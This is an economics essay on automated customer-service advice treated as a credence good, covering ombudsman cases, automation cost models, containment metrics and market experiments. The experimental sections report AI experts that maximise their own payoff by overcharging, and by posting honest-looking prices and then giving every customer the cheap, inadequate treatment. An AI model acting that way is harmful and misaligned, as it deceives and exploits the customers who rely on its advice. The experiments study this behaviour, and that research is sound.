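# Automating advice when customers cannot judge its quality

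## Advice that customers cannot judge

Banks, airlines, tax-software companies and public offices answer many questions from customers, such as what a fee comes to, which form applies, or whether a cancelled ticket earns a refund. Until recently, human agents employed by these organisations answered most of them. Assistants, which are software systems that answer customers directly, now do much of this work. Some of their answers are wrong, as some of the human agents' were. How much harm a wrong answer does, and who suffers it, depends heavily on whether the customer can tell that it is wrong. Often the customer cannot, even after acting on it. Economists call such services credence goods, meaning goods or services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. They have studied them since the 1970s, mostly with doctors and car mechanics in mind.

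A British mortgage dispute shows how a wrong answer can come to light. In July 2023 a landlord, Mrs H, asked her bank when she and her husband could first repay their mortgage without an early repayment charge, the fee for ending a fixed-rate loan before its term. The bank wrote back that the date was 1 February 2024, when it meant 1 February 2025. The couple gave their tenant notice and arranged a sale. When Mrs H rang on 2 February 2024 for the final sum, it included the charge. The bank offered £100 for its typing error but kept the charge. The couple's complaint went to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms. In its 2024 decision *DRN-5106745*, the ombudsman Ruth Stevenson held that the bank's response was fair because it had given the right date on other occasions and the couple should have checked.

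Errors that promise customers too much tend to come to light, but errors that talk them out of something they could have had tend to go unnoticed. Mrs H discovered the bank's mistake because it promised her a saving, and when she tried to collect it, she got a bill instead. If the bank had wrongly told her that a charge applied, she might have kept the mortgage, and nothing would have happened to reveal the mistake. Something like this may have happened to a young couple in New Zealand. By their account, their mortgage broker warned them in 2024 of a penalty of several thousand dollars for leaving their home loan early, so they put off a move abroad. In 2025 their bank confirmed that no penalty would have applied. The broker disputes their account, and their claim failed, partly because any loss was speculative, according to *Break-fee*, a case note from the Financial Dispute Resolution Service,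 a New Zealand complaints body.

### What the customer learns, and when

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a drinking glass, before paying, but they learn the quality of an experience good, such as a car, only by using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, such as a repair, whose quality buyers often cannot judge even after use. Winand Emons explains why in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*. New brake shoes work just as well if the old ones would have lasted for years, and a wisdom tooth may ache even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the service was good or bad.

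*The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck et al., distinguishes two meanings of "credence good" in the literature. In the first, customers do not know what they need but notice how well off they end up. In the second, they know what they want, such as organic food, but cannot observe what they got or how it benefited them. Wrong advice from a bank can be hard to judge in both ways. Mrs H did not know which date applied to her, and a customer who is wrongly told that no refund is due may never notice being poorer.

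Customers experience the wait, the courtesy and the clarity of a conversation with a bank, but whether the advice is correct and fits their situation is often a credence matter, which they cannot judge even afterwards. The Lending Standards Board's *Customer Outcomes in Digital Communication Journeys* (2025) used 190 webchat journeys by mystery shoppers at ten British banks and lenders to identify what customers value and what makes an experience good or bad. Reports from customers or mystery shoppers can measure correctness only where the person already knows the right answer. Testers with an answer key, which customers lack, can check correctness. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reported that major AI models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases, though these were general models and not the banks' own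 assistants.

### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

Most later theory starts from the model in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). A customer has either a small problem or a big one and does not know which. An expert diagnoses the problem, then recommends and provides a treatment. The cheap treatment fixes only the small problem, while the expensive one fixes either.

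The expert can misuse this knowledge in three ways, which *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates with a car's leaking cooler. Undertreatment is replacing only the gasket when the whole cooler needs replacing, which is cheap but does not solve the problem. Overtreatment is fitting a new cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, which costs more than necessary. Overcharging is fitting a gasket and billing for a cooler. Three of the four possible pairings of problem and treatment leave the customer with a working car, so the customer can notice only undertreatment, when the cooler leaks again.

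Two protections matter in this model, verifiability and liability. Verifiability means the customer can observe which service the expert provided, though not whether it was the right one, as when a mechanic hands over the old part. This rules out overcharging. Liability means the expert must solve the problem or bear the cost of failing to, which rules out undertreatment. Each still leaves room for other kinds of cheating, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that prices can prevent these, provided that customers are alike and go through with the treatment once they have the diagnosis.

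With verifiability, customers work out from the price list which job earns the mechanic more. If coolers carry the bigger margin, the mechanic will fit one for everyone, and customers, expecting this, will pay less for the visit. The mechanic therefore does best by setting the same margin on both jobs, which removes any reason to misdiagnose. Under liability alone, charging the same price for both jobs has a similar effect, because the mechanic gains nothing by billing for a cooler instead of a gasket and loses money by fitting a cooler needlessly.

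All of this depends on a posted price for the treatment, but a bank or an airline usually charges nothing for answering a question. The model still fits customer service reasonably well if the assistant represents the cheap treatment, which solves only simple queries, and the human agent represents the costly one.

| | Simple query | Hard query |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers | Solved at low cost | Undertreatment: the answer is wrong or does not fit |
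| Human agent answers | Solved, at more cost than necessary | Solved |

When both answers are free to the customer, the seller always earns a better margin on the assistant, so in the model it gives everybody the assistant. The resulting loss per customer is *h*(*v* − *k*), where *h* is the share of hard queries, *v* is the value of solving one, and *k* is the extra cost of a human agent. Automating everything does little harm when hard queries are rare or when solving one is worth little more than the human agent's time. This is more likely to be true of balance enquiries than of questions about when to sell a house.

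Verifiability does not help much here, because a customer who knows that software wrote the reply still does not know whether the query was hard. That leaves liability, which works only if somebody notices the failure. The owner of a leaking car notices, but a wrong date for a fee reads just like a right one, so the customer may go away satisfied in all four cases instead of three.

### Advice about a choice

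Recommendations are even harder to judge than statements of fact. Emons and Lenhard (2023), in *The Economics of Advice*, model a customer who must pick one of three products, such as a racing, touring or city bicycle. Each is worth between 0 and 1 to the customer, with every value equally likely, so a blind pick is worth 1/2 on average. The seller can see which product suits the customer best, so a truthful recommendation raises the average to 3/4. The advice is therefore worth 1/4.

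After the purchase, the customer learns how good the chosen bicycle is but not how good the other two were. If it turns out to be worth 0.6, it could have been the best of the three or the worst. So the bicycle is an experience good, while the recommendation is a credence good. A seller without competitors may exploit this by steering customers away from the product that is most expensive to make. In the model, sellers recommend honestly when they charge a separate fee for the recommendation or compete with other sellers.

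The New Zealand couple were in much the same position. They saw how staying turned out, but nobody can show them the careers they would have had or the house prices they would have faced abroad.

Advice about a fee can be easier to judge, since the customer can in principle read the contract. The mortgage papers that Mrs H and her husband received in 2020 set out when the charge would apply. But the contract does not always give the answer. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank’s explanation of threshold for early repayment charge unclear* (2026), another New Zealand case, a borrower could repay an extra 5% a year without charge. The bank counted lump sums and higher regular repayments differently towards that limit, and neither the contract clause nor the bank's website explained this. The borrower said he had missed chances to reduce the loan sooner.

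### Dishonest advice and incompetent advice

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the expert always knows the right treatment and fails customers by choice. They set differences in ability aside in a footnote, as less specific to credence goods. Plenty of human advice fits this model. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite an undercover study of life insurance in India in which sellers commonly recommended whatever raised their commissions, and as few as 5% of recommendations were suitable. The model does not describe a software assistant that misstates a fee. The assistant earns no commission and gives a wrong answer because it cannot reliably produce the right one, and no reward or penalty attached to that single answer would have changed it.

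*The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) adds differences in experts' ability to the standard model. Some experts always diagnose correctly, others do so only with a certain probability, and customers cannot tell which are which. When both types charge the same prices, weak experts earn more, and strong experts less, than they would if customers could tell them apart. Some of the model's possible outcomes are efficient. In others, all experts give every customer the same treatment whatever the diagnosis, so a slightly better diagnosis is wasted. A large enough improvement in the weak experts' ability guarantees an efficient outcome, and Liu, Rasch and colleagues mention AI tools as one way to achieve this.

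The results on penalties apply directly to automated advice. Small fines for insufficient treatment work well when success or failure is verifiable. A large fine may separate good experts from bad ones, but the outcome may or may not be efficient. For a poor diagnostician, giving everyone the same treatment can even be best, which lends some support to a simple assistant that doesn't try to sort its queries.

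The basic version of this model treats an expert's ability as fixed, but a firm chooses its assistant, can test it before release, and decides which queries go to a human agent. Each wrong answer may therefore be an honest mistake even though the firm made a calculated decision to let software handle hard queries. The firm is also better placed than its customers to know how often the assistant errs. The mechanic has a similar advantage over the car owner, but it concerns the individual repair rather than the error rate.

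One possible remedy is to have the assistant answer first and a human agent step in if it fails. Bester and Dahm (2014), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, study this kind of sequence in general terms. In their model, a costly treatment solves the problem later if the cheap one fails, and payment can depend only on the customer's own report of how things went. The ideal result is always attainable if delay does no harm, and it becomes harder to attain as delay matters more. In customer service, the weak point is the customer's report. Customers who get no answer will ask for a person, but those who get a plausible wrong answer have no reason to, so the human agent never sees their queries.

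### What must happen before a bad answer costs the firm anything

Four things have to happen before the firm pays for a bad answer, and the absence of any one is enough to spare it.

1. Someone detects the error. In January 2025 a customer, Mr O, noticed a mistake in a script that Barclays read out to people opening certain products. He said it had been wrong for ten years, and the bank accepted that it was wrong. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5671811*, he received nothing, because someone who spots an error at once has not been misled by it. The ombudsman could not take up the case of other customers on his behalf. Those with a better claim than his may well not know that they have one.

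2. Someone traces the error to the firm. Mrs H could point to a written message, and the bank admitted it, although she could no longer open the message once the account had closed. The New Zealand couple had only their memory of a conversation, which the broker denied.

3. The customer can leave or claim. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, point to evidence, which they admit is sketchy, that the main thing holding firms to their promises is the loss of future business and not the courts. That threat is weak against a bank whose customer must pay a charge to leave, and it hardly exists for a tax office. What remains is a claim, which needs a court or a complaints body willing to hear it.

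4. The sum is large enough to matter. Here the amount that counts is often much smaller than the customer expects. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Loan agreement spelt out possibility of early repayment fee* (2019), branch staff told a customer, Crystal, that she would pay no fee for ending her loan early, and a week later the bank asked for $1,400. The scheme asked what she would have done with the right answer. She would have tried another bank, and its offer turned out to be worse. All she had lost was the chance to shop around, and the scheme thought the $800 that her bank had already offered was fair.

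## Why a firm deploys an assistant that makes more mistakes

A firm that replaces human agents with software saves on wages by the next payroll, but it may never bear the losses from wrong answers. Economists who study automation have a standard method for calculating what this saving is worth to the firm and to everyone else. They developed it for machines that do a job about as well as the workers did, so it needs an extra term when the software makes more mistakes.

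### The task model and so-so automation

The task model treats any product or service as a set of tasks, each done by whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost. In a bank's service centre, the tasks might include checking a caller's identity, looking up a balance and explaining a fee. Automation in this model means that software takes over a task people used to do. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a survey of the field, separates two consequences. The displacement effect is the loss of the task to workers. The productivity effect arises because the task becomes cheaper, so the economy can produce more and demand for the remaining work rises. The productivity effect offsets the displacement effect only to the extent that costs fall.

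For small changes, the gain comes down to one multiplication:

*productivity gain = labour share × share of labour's tasks automated × cost saving on those tasks*

The labour share is the part of a firm's value added that it pays in wages. Suppose it is 60%, and software takes over a tenth of the workers' tasks. If the software is 30% cheaper than the workers at those tasks, productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 1.8%. If it is only 3% cheaper, the gain is 0.18%, although the workers lose just as many tasks.

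The 3% case is what Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call so-so automation, which displaces workers while raising productivity little or not at all. In Restrepo's version of the model, automation can lower the displaced group's real wages only if the cost saving is small and the workers cannot easily move to other tasks. New kinds of work can make up for the lost tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute the slow growth of US employment over three decades to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

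Acemoglu told MIT News that so-so technologies, such as airlines' automated phone menus, reduce a firm's costs "a little bit". In an interview with Brown, *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, he gave four reasons why firms buy them anyway. Some of the work moves to customers, who wait and press keys until they reach a person who can help. Even a small gain benefits a firm that does not bear the social cost of displacing its workers. Some managers believe the hype, and others accept poor results now because they expect the data and experience to be valuable in ten years. Acemoglu added that US airlines face little competition, so annoyed passengers have few alternatives.

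Tax may also favour the assistant over human advisers. Acemoglu, writing for the IMF in 2021, estimated that the US taxed investment in software and equipment at less than 5%, down from about 15% two decades earlier and well below the rate on labour.

Wages can also push a firm to deploy such an assistant. Some jobs pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, because of union contracts, licensing rules or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows that firms have an excessive incentive to automate these jobs, because a firm compares the machine's cost with the wage it pays, not with what the worker would produce in another job. The paper estimates that automation displaced US workers from jobs paying about 35% more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a human agent's time costs the bank $6 a contact, including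 a 35% premium, and would be worth about $4.44 elsewhere. Software costing $5 a contact then saves the bank $1 but costs 56 cents more than the agent's time is worth elsewhere.

They estimate that cost savings from automation raised US productivity by 3% between 1980 and 2016, but that this kind of misdirected automation cancelled 60–90% of the gain. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, an MIT News article on the paper, gives a hypothetical example of call-centre technology that makes a business less productive but more profitable. The estimate covers the whole economy, and many service centres, especially outsourced ones, may pay no premium.

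### Objections to the idea

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson class algorithms that displace skilled customer-service representatives and then perform badly as so-so automation. The economist Joshua Gans thinks firms are more careful than this. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, he replies that reorganising a business around AI is hard, so firms do it only where the gain is large. He also sees no evidence that they take a short-term view of what their workers contribute, though he expects jobs in remote customer service to decline fairly quickly. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *Do we want less automation?* that automating some tasks can make workers more productive at others. For instance, an assistant that handles balance enquiries may give human agents more time for difficult mortgages.

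Studies that compare firms with and without robots cannot show whether workers as a whole gained, even when the results seem to support the optimists. Restrepo's survey explains that a firm that cuts its costs takes sales from its rivals and may hire people to meet the extra demand, while the rivals lay people off. AEI's *The Economics of AI and the Impending Robot Takeover Part I* describes research on Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised output by 20–25% within four years and added jobs, while firms without robots lost many jobs.

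Whether a technology is so-so also depends on when it is judged. Acemoglu told Brown that self-checkout, another of his examples, could become efficient in ten or fifteen years. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that AI may be on the falling part of a "J-curve", in which measured productivity dips while firms reorganise and rises later. A phone menu from 2020 is therefore poor evidence about an assistant in 2026. The same caution applies to Acemoglu's 2024 forecast that AI would add only about 0.06% a year to productivity growth, which a forum post, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, sets out and disputes.

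Gans's argument is probably right about costs that firms can see, because a firm that has to pay for its assistant's failures will hesitate to install a bad one. The argument is much less reassuring about advice that customers cannot judge, because the firm can gain a lot while the losses fall on people who never complain.

### Adding the mistakes

The basic task model assumes that the machine is a perfect substitute for the worker. Restrepo mentions in a footnote that this may not hold for customer interaction, since some people prefer dealing with humans. A firm that ignores this preference may lose business, because customers know whether they like talking to software. They often cannot observe its accuracy, so its mistakes may not drive them away.

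Here is an example with invented but plausible numbers. A human agent costs $6 a contact and gives a wrong answer 5% of the time. An assistant costs $0.50 and gives a wrong answer 15% of the time. Each wrong answer does the customer $100 of harm.

- With human agents, the total cost per contact is $6 plus 5% of $100, or $11.
- With the assistant, it is $0.50 plus 15% of $100, or $15.50.

The switch cuts the firm's own costs by $5.50 per contact, or 92%, but leaves the firm and its customers together $4.50 worse off. The automation looks excellent in the firm's accounts, where even the cost per correct answer falls from about $6.32 to $0.59. The combined loss arises entirely because wrong answers do damage rather than simply being useless.

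What the firm does depends on its borne share, the fraction of the harm from wrong advice that falls on the firm that gave it. The assistant adds ten errors per hundred contacts, or $10 of expected harm per contact. The firm gains from the switch if

*saving per contact > borne share × extra error rate × harm per error*

With these numbers, the firm deploys the assistant whenever it bears less than 55% of the harm, because its share of the $10 harm is then less than the $5.50 it gains. A firm can do this without being indifferent to its customers. A bank that compensated half of all the harm it caused would still gain 50 cents on each contact.

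Most firms probably bear much less than half of the harm, because so few errors are discovered. Suppose that customers detect one error in ten and the firm compensates each of those in full. The firm then bears 10% of the harm, so the extra errors cost it $1 per contact against a saving of $5.50. It would be indifferent between the assistant and human agents if it had to pay 5.5 times the harm, or $550, for every detected error. It would bear the full expected harm if it had to pay ten times, or $1,000. These figures assume that the firm pays the same amount for human agents' mistakes. If it had to pay only for the assistant's, it might keep human agents even where the assistant was better.

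Changing one number at a time shows how much the verdict depends on the kind of question.

| Change to the example | Total cost, human agent | Total cost, assistant | Firm deploys if its borne share is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11.00 | $15.50 | below 55% |
| Assistant errs 8% of the time | $11.00 | $8.50 | anything up to 100% |
| An error does $30 of harm | $7.50 | $5.00 | anything up to 100% |
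| An error does $1,000 of harm | $56.00 | $150.50 | below 5.5% |
| Assistant costs $5 a contact | $11.00 | $20.00 | below 10% |

An assistant can be better for society than human agents even if it makes more mistakes. If each error does $100 of harm, this is true as long as the assistant's error rate is less than 5.5 percentage points above theirs. An assistant that makes fewer errors than the staff improves the advice as well as cutting the cost. With the original ten-point gap, the assistant is better whenever an error does less than $55 of harm. Many errors about opening hours and delivery dates must do much less harm than that. But when an error does $1,000 of harm, as it may in a question about repaying a mortgage, the harm from the same assistant's extra errors is far greater than the money it saves.

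In the last row of the table, the assistant is so-so even by the firm's own accounting. It saves only $1, and compensating customers for one error in ten would use up that saving. A manager might well drop such a system. The worst outcome for customers is more likely to come from an assistant cheap enough that the firm keeps it despite a fair number of complaints.

The firm's share of an error's cost can even be negative. If an assistant wrongly tells a passenger that no $100 refund is due, the passenger loses $100 and the airline keeps it. Economists would count this as a transfer rather than a loss to society, but it gives the airline a reason not to fix the error. Mistaken promises are also easier to notice than mistaken refusals, so a firm that fixes only the errors it notices may end up with an assistant whose remaining mistakes mostly favour the firm, without anyone planning it.

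*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a similar choice, in which a service firm can keep a team of people who improve an AI model's output or automate part of the team's work to save on payroll. Buyers in the model pay in proportion to quality, so the firm loses revenue if quality drops. This assumption is sensible for clients who can tell good work from bad, but a bank's customers will not pay extra for correct answers that they cannot distinguish from wrong ones. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models how an organisation assigns a task to a human or an AI system based on cost and risk. For credence goods, it matters whose risk the firm counts, because it can assign every task in its own best interest and still choose badly for its customers.

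### What a contact costs

Reliable figures for the cost of a single contact are scarce. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted in January that generative AI in customer service would cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which is more than many offshore human agents will cost. It cites rising data-centre costs, an end to subsidised prices from AI vendors, and more complex uses that need more computing and expensive specialists.

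Cost per resolution is also a stricter measure than cost per contact. An assistant that costs $0.50 a contact and solves half of its cases costs $1 per resolution, before counting the human agents who handle the other half. If the assistant in the example cost $3 a contact, the firm would save $3 a contact and would deploy it only if the firm bore less than 30% of the cost of the assistant's mistakes. At $3, the assistant would cost more than an offshore human agent at $2.50, so the firm would lose money by deploying it even if the firm paid nothing for its mistakes.

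This forecast could easily be wrong, since it depends on vendors' prices and heavier use outweighing any fall in the cost of running the models. But it gives a reason to doubt that software will always be the cheaper option. Even if the forecast came true, it would do little to protect customers, because a firm that replaced its assistant with the cheapest available human agents would still have little reason to care whether their answers were right.

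### Managers reward what they can measure

The example so far assumes that the firm knows its error rates. Often the managers who choose an assistant know the cost of each customer contact to the cent but have only a vague idea of how many answers are wrong.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only imperfect signals of the results and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus tied to those signals. A bigger bonus for one task draws the worker's attention away from the others. For example, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces but lower quality if quality is hard to check. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus for the measurable one should be. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even when the employer can measure part of the output well.

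According to Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, service-centre managers used to earn bonuses for keeping calls short, and human agents responded by rushing customers, cutting off complicated calls and skipping research they should have done. This trade-press account gives no data, but it is what the theory predicts. A manager whose bonus depends on cost per contact has the same reason to let an assistant answer questions it gets wrong.

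Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy, which is to put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another, with weak ones. A bank, for example, would set a tough cost target for balance enquiries and none for advice about mortgages. Sorting the queries is difficult, however, since a question that looks simple may not be.

A related problem arises when one organisation pays another to provide a service. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should run a prison itself and when it should hire a contractor. The contractor can put effort *e* into cutting costs. This saves *c*(*e*) but lowers the quality of the service by *b*(*e*), and no contract can describe quality fully enough to forbid it. The best level of effort for society is where one more dollar of effort saves exactly a dollar after subtracting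 the lost quality, so *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1. The contractor keeps the savings and ignores the lost quality, so it continues until *c*′(*e*) = 1. Each further cut saves less than the one before, so the contractor reaches this point later and cuts too much. A government employee has a weaker motive to cut, since the government must approve the change and the employee receives only part of the benefit.

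The model applies quite directly to a public office that hires a company to run its assistant. It applies by analogy to a bank answering its own customers, because an account agreement seldom specifies how often the bank's answers must be correct. The bank's customers are worse off than the government in the model in two ways. First, Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves, but in the worked example it destroys $10 to save $5.50. Second, they assume that the government can see quality fall, even though it could not prove this to a court, whereas the bank's customers cannot see it. They add that competition between contractors typically strengthens the case for private provision, but it can do little for buyers who cannot tell which seller gives better answers.

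### The containment rate

Many firms judge their assistants by the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a human agent, whether or not the problem was solved. A customer who hangs up in frustration counts as contained, just like one who got the right answer. The rate is easy to calculate and closely tied to the saving on wages. CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* traces it to early automated phone systems, which were meant to reduce demand for human agents.

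An invented comparison shows how far this can mislead a manager choosing between two assistants.

| Outcome per 100 conversations | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer gets a correct answer | 60 | 50 |
| Customer accepts a wrong answer | 5 | 15 |
| Customer gives up | 5 | 15 |
| Customer reaches a human agent | 30 | 20 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |

Assistant B scores higher because it fails more people without passing them on. An average over all queries can also hide large differences between types of query. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17% of billing disputes.

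Gartner (2022) recommended that firms "enhance customer containment" by making chatbots easier to use. By September 2026, Gartner (2026) was warning them against "containment traps" and telling them to put reliability ahead of reach. It had found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Still, in a survey of 3,566 customers earlier that year, Gartner (2026) found that half thought generative AI made dealing with companies easier, although 87% called access to a human agent essential.

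These figures give firms a commercial reason to fix the failures that customers notice. Counting repeat contacts, as New York City has proposed, would reveal more of those failures. Neither the commercial incentive nor the count would do much to help the customers in the second row of the table, who may give the assistant full marks in a satisfaction survey.

Somebody who knows the right answers has to read a sample of the conversations to find those errors. If the true error rate is 15%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points of it. At $20 per conversation, the check would cost $20,000. A firm that saves $5.50 on each of a million contacts saves $5.5 million, so it can afford to find out how often its assistant is wrong. But it has much less reason to check if the result would only oblige it to spend some of that saving.

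## Experiments with human and AI experts in a market

At a real bank, it is hard to tell why customers get bad advice, because prices, staff, legal exposure and reputation all change together. In a small laboratory market, economists can change one of these at a time. They also know what each customer needed, so they can count exactly how many were mistreated. Several teams have used the same market game, first with people and more recently with AI systems as the experts, the customers or both.

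### The game and its predictions

The game is a numerical version of Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model of cheap and expensive treatments. Four experts compete for four customers, each of whom is equally likely to have a big or a small problem. The expert can identify the problem without error and at no cost. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2, and the expensive one, the only one that solves a big problem, costs 6. The customer gains 10 from a solution and nothing from a failed treatment, but pays in both cases. Experts first post a price for each treatment, in whole numbers. Customers compare the prices and then either choose an expert, whose treatment and bill they must accept, or stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

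*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) works out how selfish players should behave. With no institution to restrain them, experts give every customer the cheap treatment and charge the higher of their two prices. Customers foresee this and know that only half of them will get a solution, which is worth 10. A visit is therefore worth 5 minus the price on average, and customers come only if that is at least 1.6. The highest whole-number price they will accept is 3. Each customer then earns 2 on average and each expert earns 1, for a market total of 12.

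Under verifiability, equal margins keep the expert honest, as in the mechanic example. Prices of 3 and 7 leave a margin of 1 on either treatment. Customers pay 5 on average and get 10, which leaves them with 5. They would be left with 3 if an expert sold only the expensive treatment at 7, and with 2 if an expert sold only the cheap one at 3, so they choose the expert with equal margins. Total earnings in the market are 24. This prediction assumes that experts with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest, which later proved false for the AI experts.

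Liability rules out undertreatment but not overcharging, so experts bill everyone the higher price. Competition pushes that price down to 5, so the expert loses 1 on each big problem and makes 3 on each small one. Customers again keep 5, and the total is again 24. Overcharging does not reduce the total because it only moves money from customer to expert, and customers who expect it compare experts by their higher price.

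Total income doubles because half of the customers have a big problem, and treating it properly costs 4 more but yields 10. Proper treatment therefore adds 3 per customer on average, or 12 for the market. The gain per customer equals the loss, *h*(*v* − *k*), that arises when a firm gives its assistant every query, with *h* = 1/2, *v* = 10 and *k* = 4.

### How people played it

Dulleck et al. ran the game with 936 participants in 16 versions, covering every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. In versions with reputation, customers could recognise an expert who had served them before, but could not see how that expert had treated others. In versions with competition, customers could choose among experts instead of being assigned one.

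In theory, liability and verifiability work equally well, but in the experiment liability had a crucial effect and verifiability had a minor one at best. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because experts kept selling cheap treatments that were inadequate. Reputation had little influence.

The conclusion about verifiability may be a little too negative for markets where experts compete. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reprints the human results for competitive markets without liability. Its efficiency scale runs from 0%, where everyone stays out of the market, to 100%, where every customer gets the right treatment. Without verifiability either, experts undertreated 73% of big problems and efficiency was 13%. Verifiability cut undertreatment to 53% and raised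 efficiency to 34%. Adding reputation raised efficiency to 46%, but experts still undertreated more than a third of big problems.

Customers were also too trusting. In the competitive market with neither protection, 73% of them traded, even though customers earned an average of 1.21 a round, less than the 1.6 they could have earned by staying out.

### AI experts

Erlei replaced some or all of the players with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now more than two years old. Several other models of the time, including GPT-4o and some of Meta's Llama models, had trouble following the game. Players never met the same partner twice, so experts had no reputation to protect.

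In the markets where AI systems played both sides, Erlei gave some experts no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the combined payoff of expert and customer. Erlei simulated 40 markets for each combination of instruction and institution. Every AI customer approached an expert under liability, and none did without it. Without liability, experts mostly set their prices too high, and customers assumed that experts would cheat. Under verifiability, the experts told to maximise the combined payoff posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave them equal margins, and intended to treat everyone honestly. Customers would have earned 4 on average by visiting these experts, but they stayed away and received 1.6.

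For comparison, about 300 people played as experts and about 300 as customers, all online and in the United States. Roughly two-thirds of the customers entered the market without liability, and nearly 80% entered with it. About 30% of the experts intended to cheat at least one of their four customers. Another 600 or so people, in three groups of 200, then played as customers of AI experts instructed to maximise their own payoff. One group's AI experts had only their instructions, another's also had data from 300 AI–AI simulations, and the third's had 300 records of human play.

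The table gives the results for AI experts without extra data. Incomes are totals for a group's four customers and four experts. Efficiency is the group's income as a share of the most it could have earned, and it is 27% even when nobody trades.

| Market | Institution | Efficiency | Customers' income | Experts' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI customers, AI experts | None | 27% | 6.4 | 0 |
| | Verifiability | 27% | 6.4 | 0 |
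| | Liability | 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Human customers, human experts | None | 61% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| | Verifiability | 65% | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| | Liability | 84% | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Human customers, AI experts | None | 37% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| | Verifiability | 39% | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| | Liability | 84% | 7.6 | 12.4 |

Customers in the human market had a different mix of big and small problems, so incomes there are not quite comparable with the rest. Erlei corrects for this in a separate analysis. With no institution, AI experts earned 1.2 more per group than human experts, and their customers earned 4.5 less. Under liability, the market was as efficient with AI experts as with human ones, but the AI experts earned 6.6 more and the customers 3.3 less. The AI experts charged 8 for everything, so a customer whose problem they solved kept only 2.

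With these figures, an expert has the same motive as the firm in the worked example about cost per contact, because the AI makes the AI's owner richer even though it makes the market as a whole poorer.

People noticed some of the danger. With no institution, only 44–50% of them approached an AI expert, compared with 66% for a human one. Under verifiability, however, the AI experts with records of human play posted prices of 4 and 8, the kind of even-margin price list that honest people use, and attracted 67% of customers, about as many as the human experts. They then gave all of these customers the cheap treatment. Together, the customers earned 4.8, less than the 6.4 they could have had by not approaching an expert.

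The human experts in this study were far more honest than the 2011 participants, and it is not clear why. The game was played online and only once, and around 60% of the people who started dropped out at the comprehension questions, so the two groups may have been quite different. AI experts that always cheat therefore look much worse beside the people in this study, who seldom cheated, than they would beside the 2011 participants.

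### Disclosing the AI's objective

Erlei next let about 300 human experts decide whether to delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to the AI. A large majority did. In one version, the AI always maximised the expert's own payoff. In another, the expert could choose the AI's objective, and the share who delegated was 6–9 percentage points higher. Slightly more than half of those who delegated chose an objective that took the customer's payoff into account.

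Another 610 people played as customers. All of them could see which experts had delegated, but only some could see the AI's objective. With no institution, efficiency was 74% when experts had chosen the objective and customers could see it, against 51–52% in the other three versions. The share of customers who picked a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who picked one that maximised the combined payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Efficiency was still higher under liability, at 83–94% whether or not customers could see the objective.

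Experts would not necessarily disclose the AI's objective voluntarily. With no institution, they earned the most, 1.9 each, when the AI was self-interested and customers could not see its objective. They earned 1.5 each when they chose the objective and customers could see it. If disclosure was required, however, experts earned more by choosing the objective than by having to use a self-interested AI, which earned them only 1.1 each.

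The experimenters also guaranteed that every disclosure was true. A bank, however, could announce that its assistant puts customers first while instructing it to keep them away from human agents, and Erlei accepts that without regulation customers would probably not take such statements seriously. Even from a truthful statement of the assistant's aims, customers would not learn how often it is wrong.

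### A newer model, and repeated dealings

Erlei and Lukas Meub repeated the AI–AI simulations in March 2026 with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. They ran 600 one-off markets and then 16-round markets in which prices and customers could adjust.

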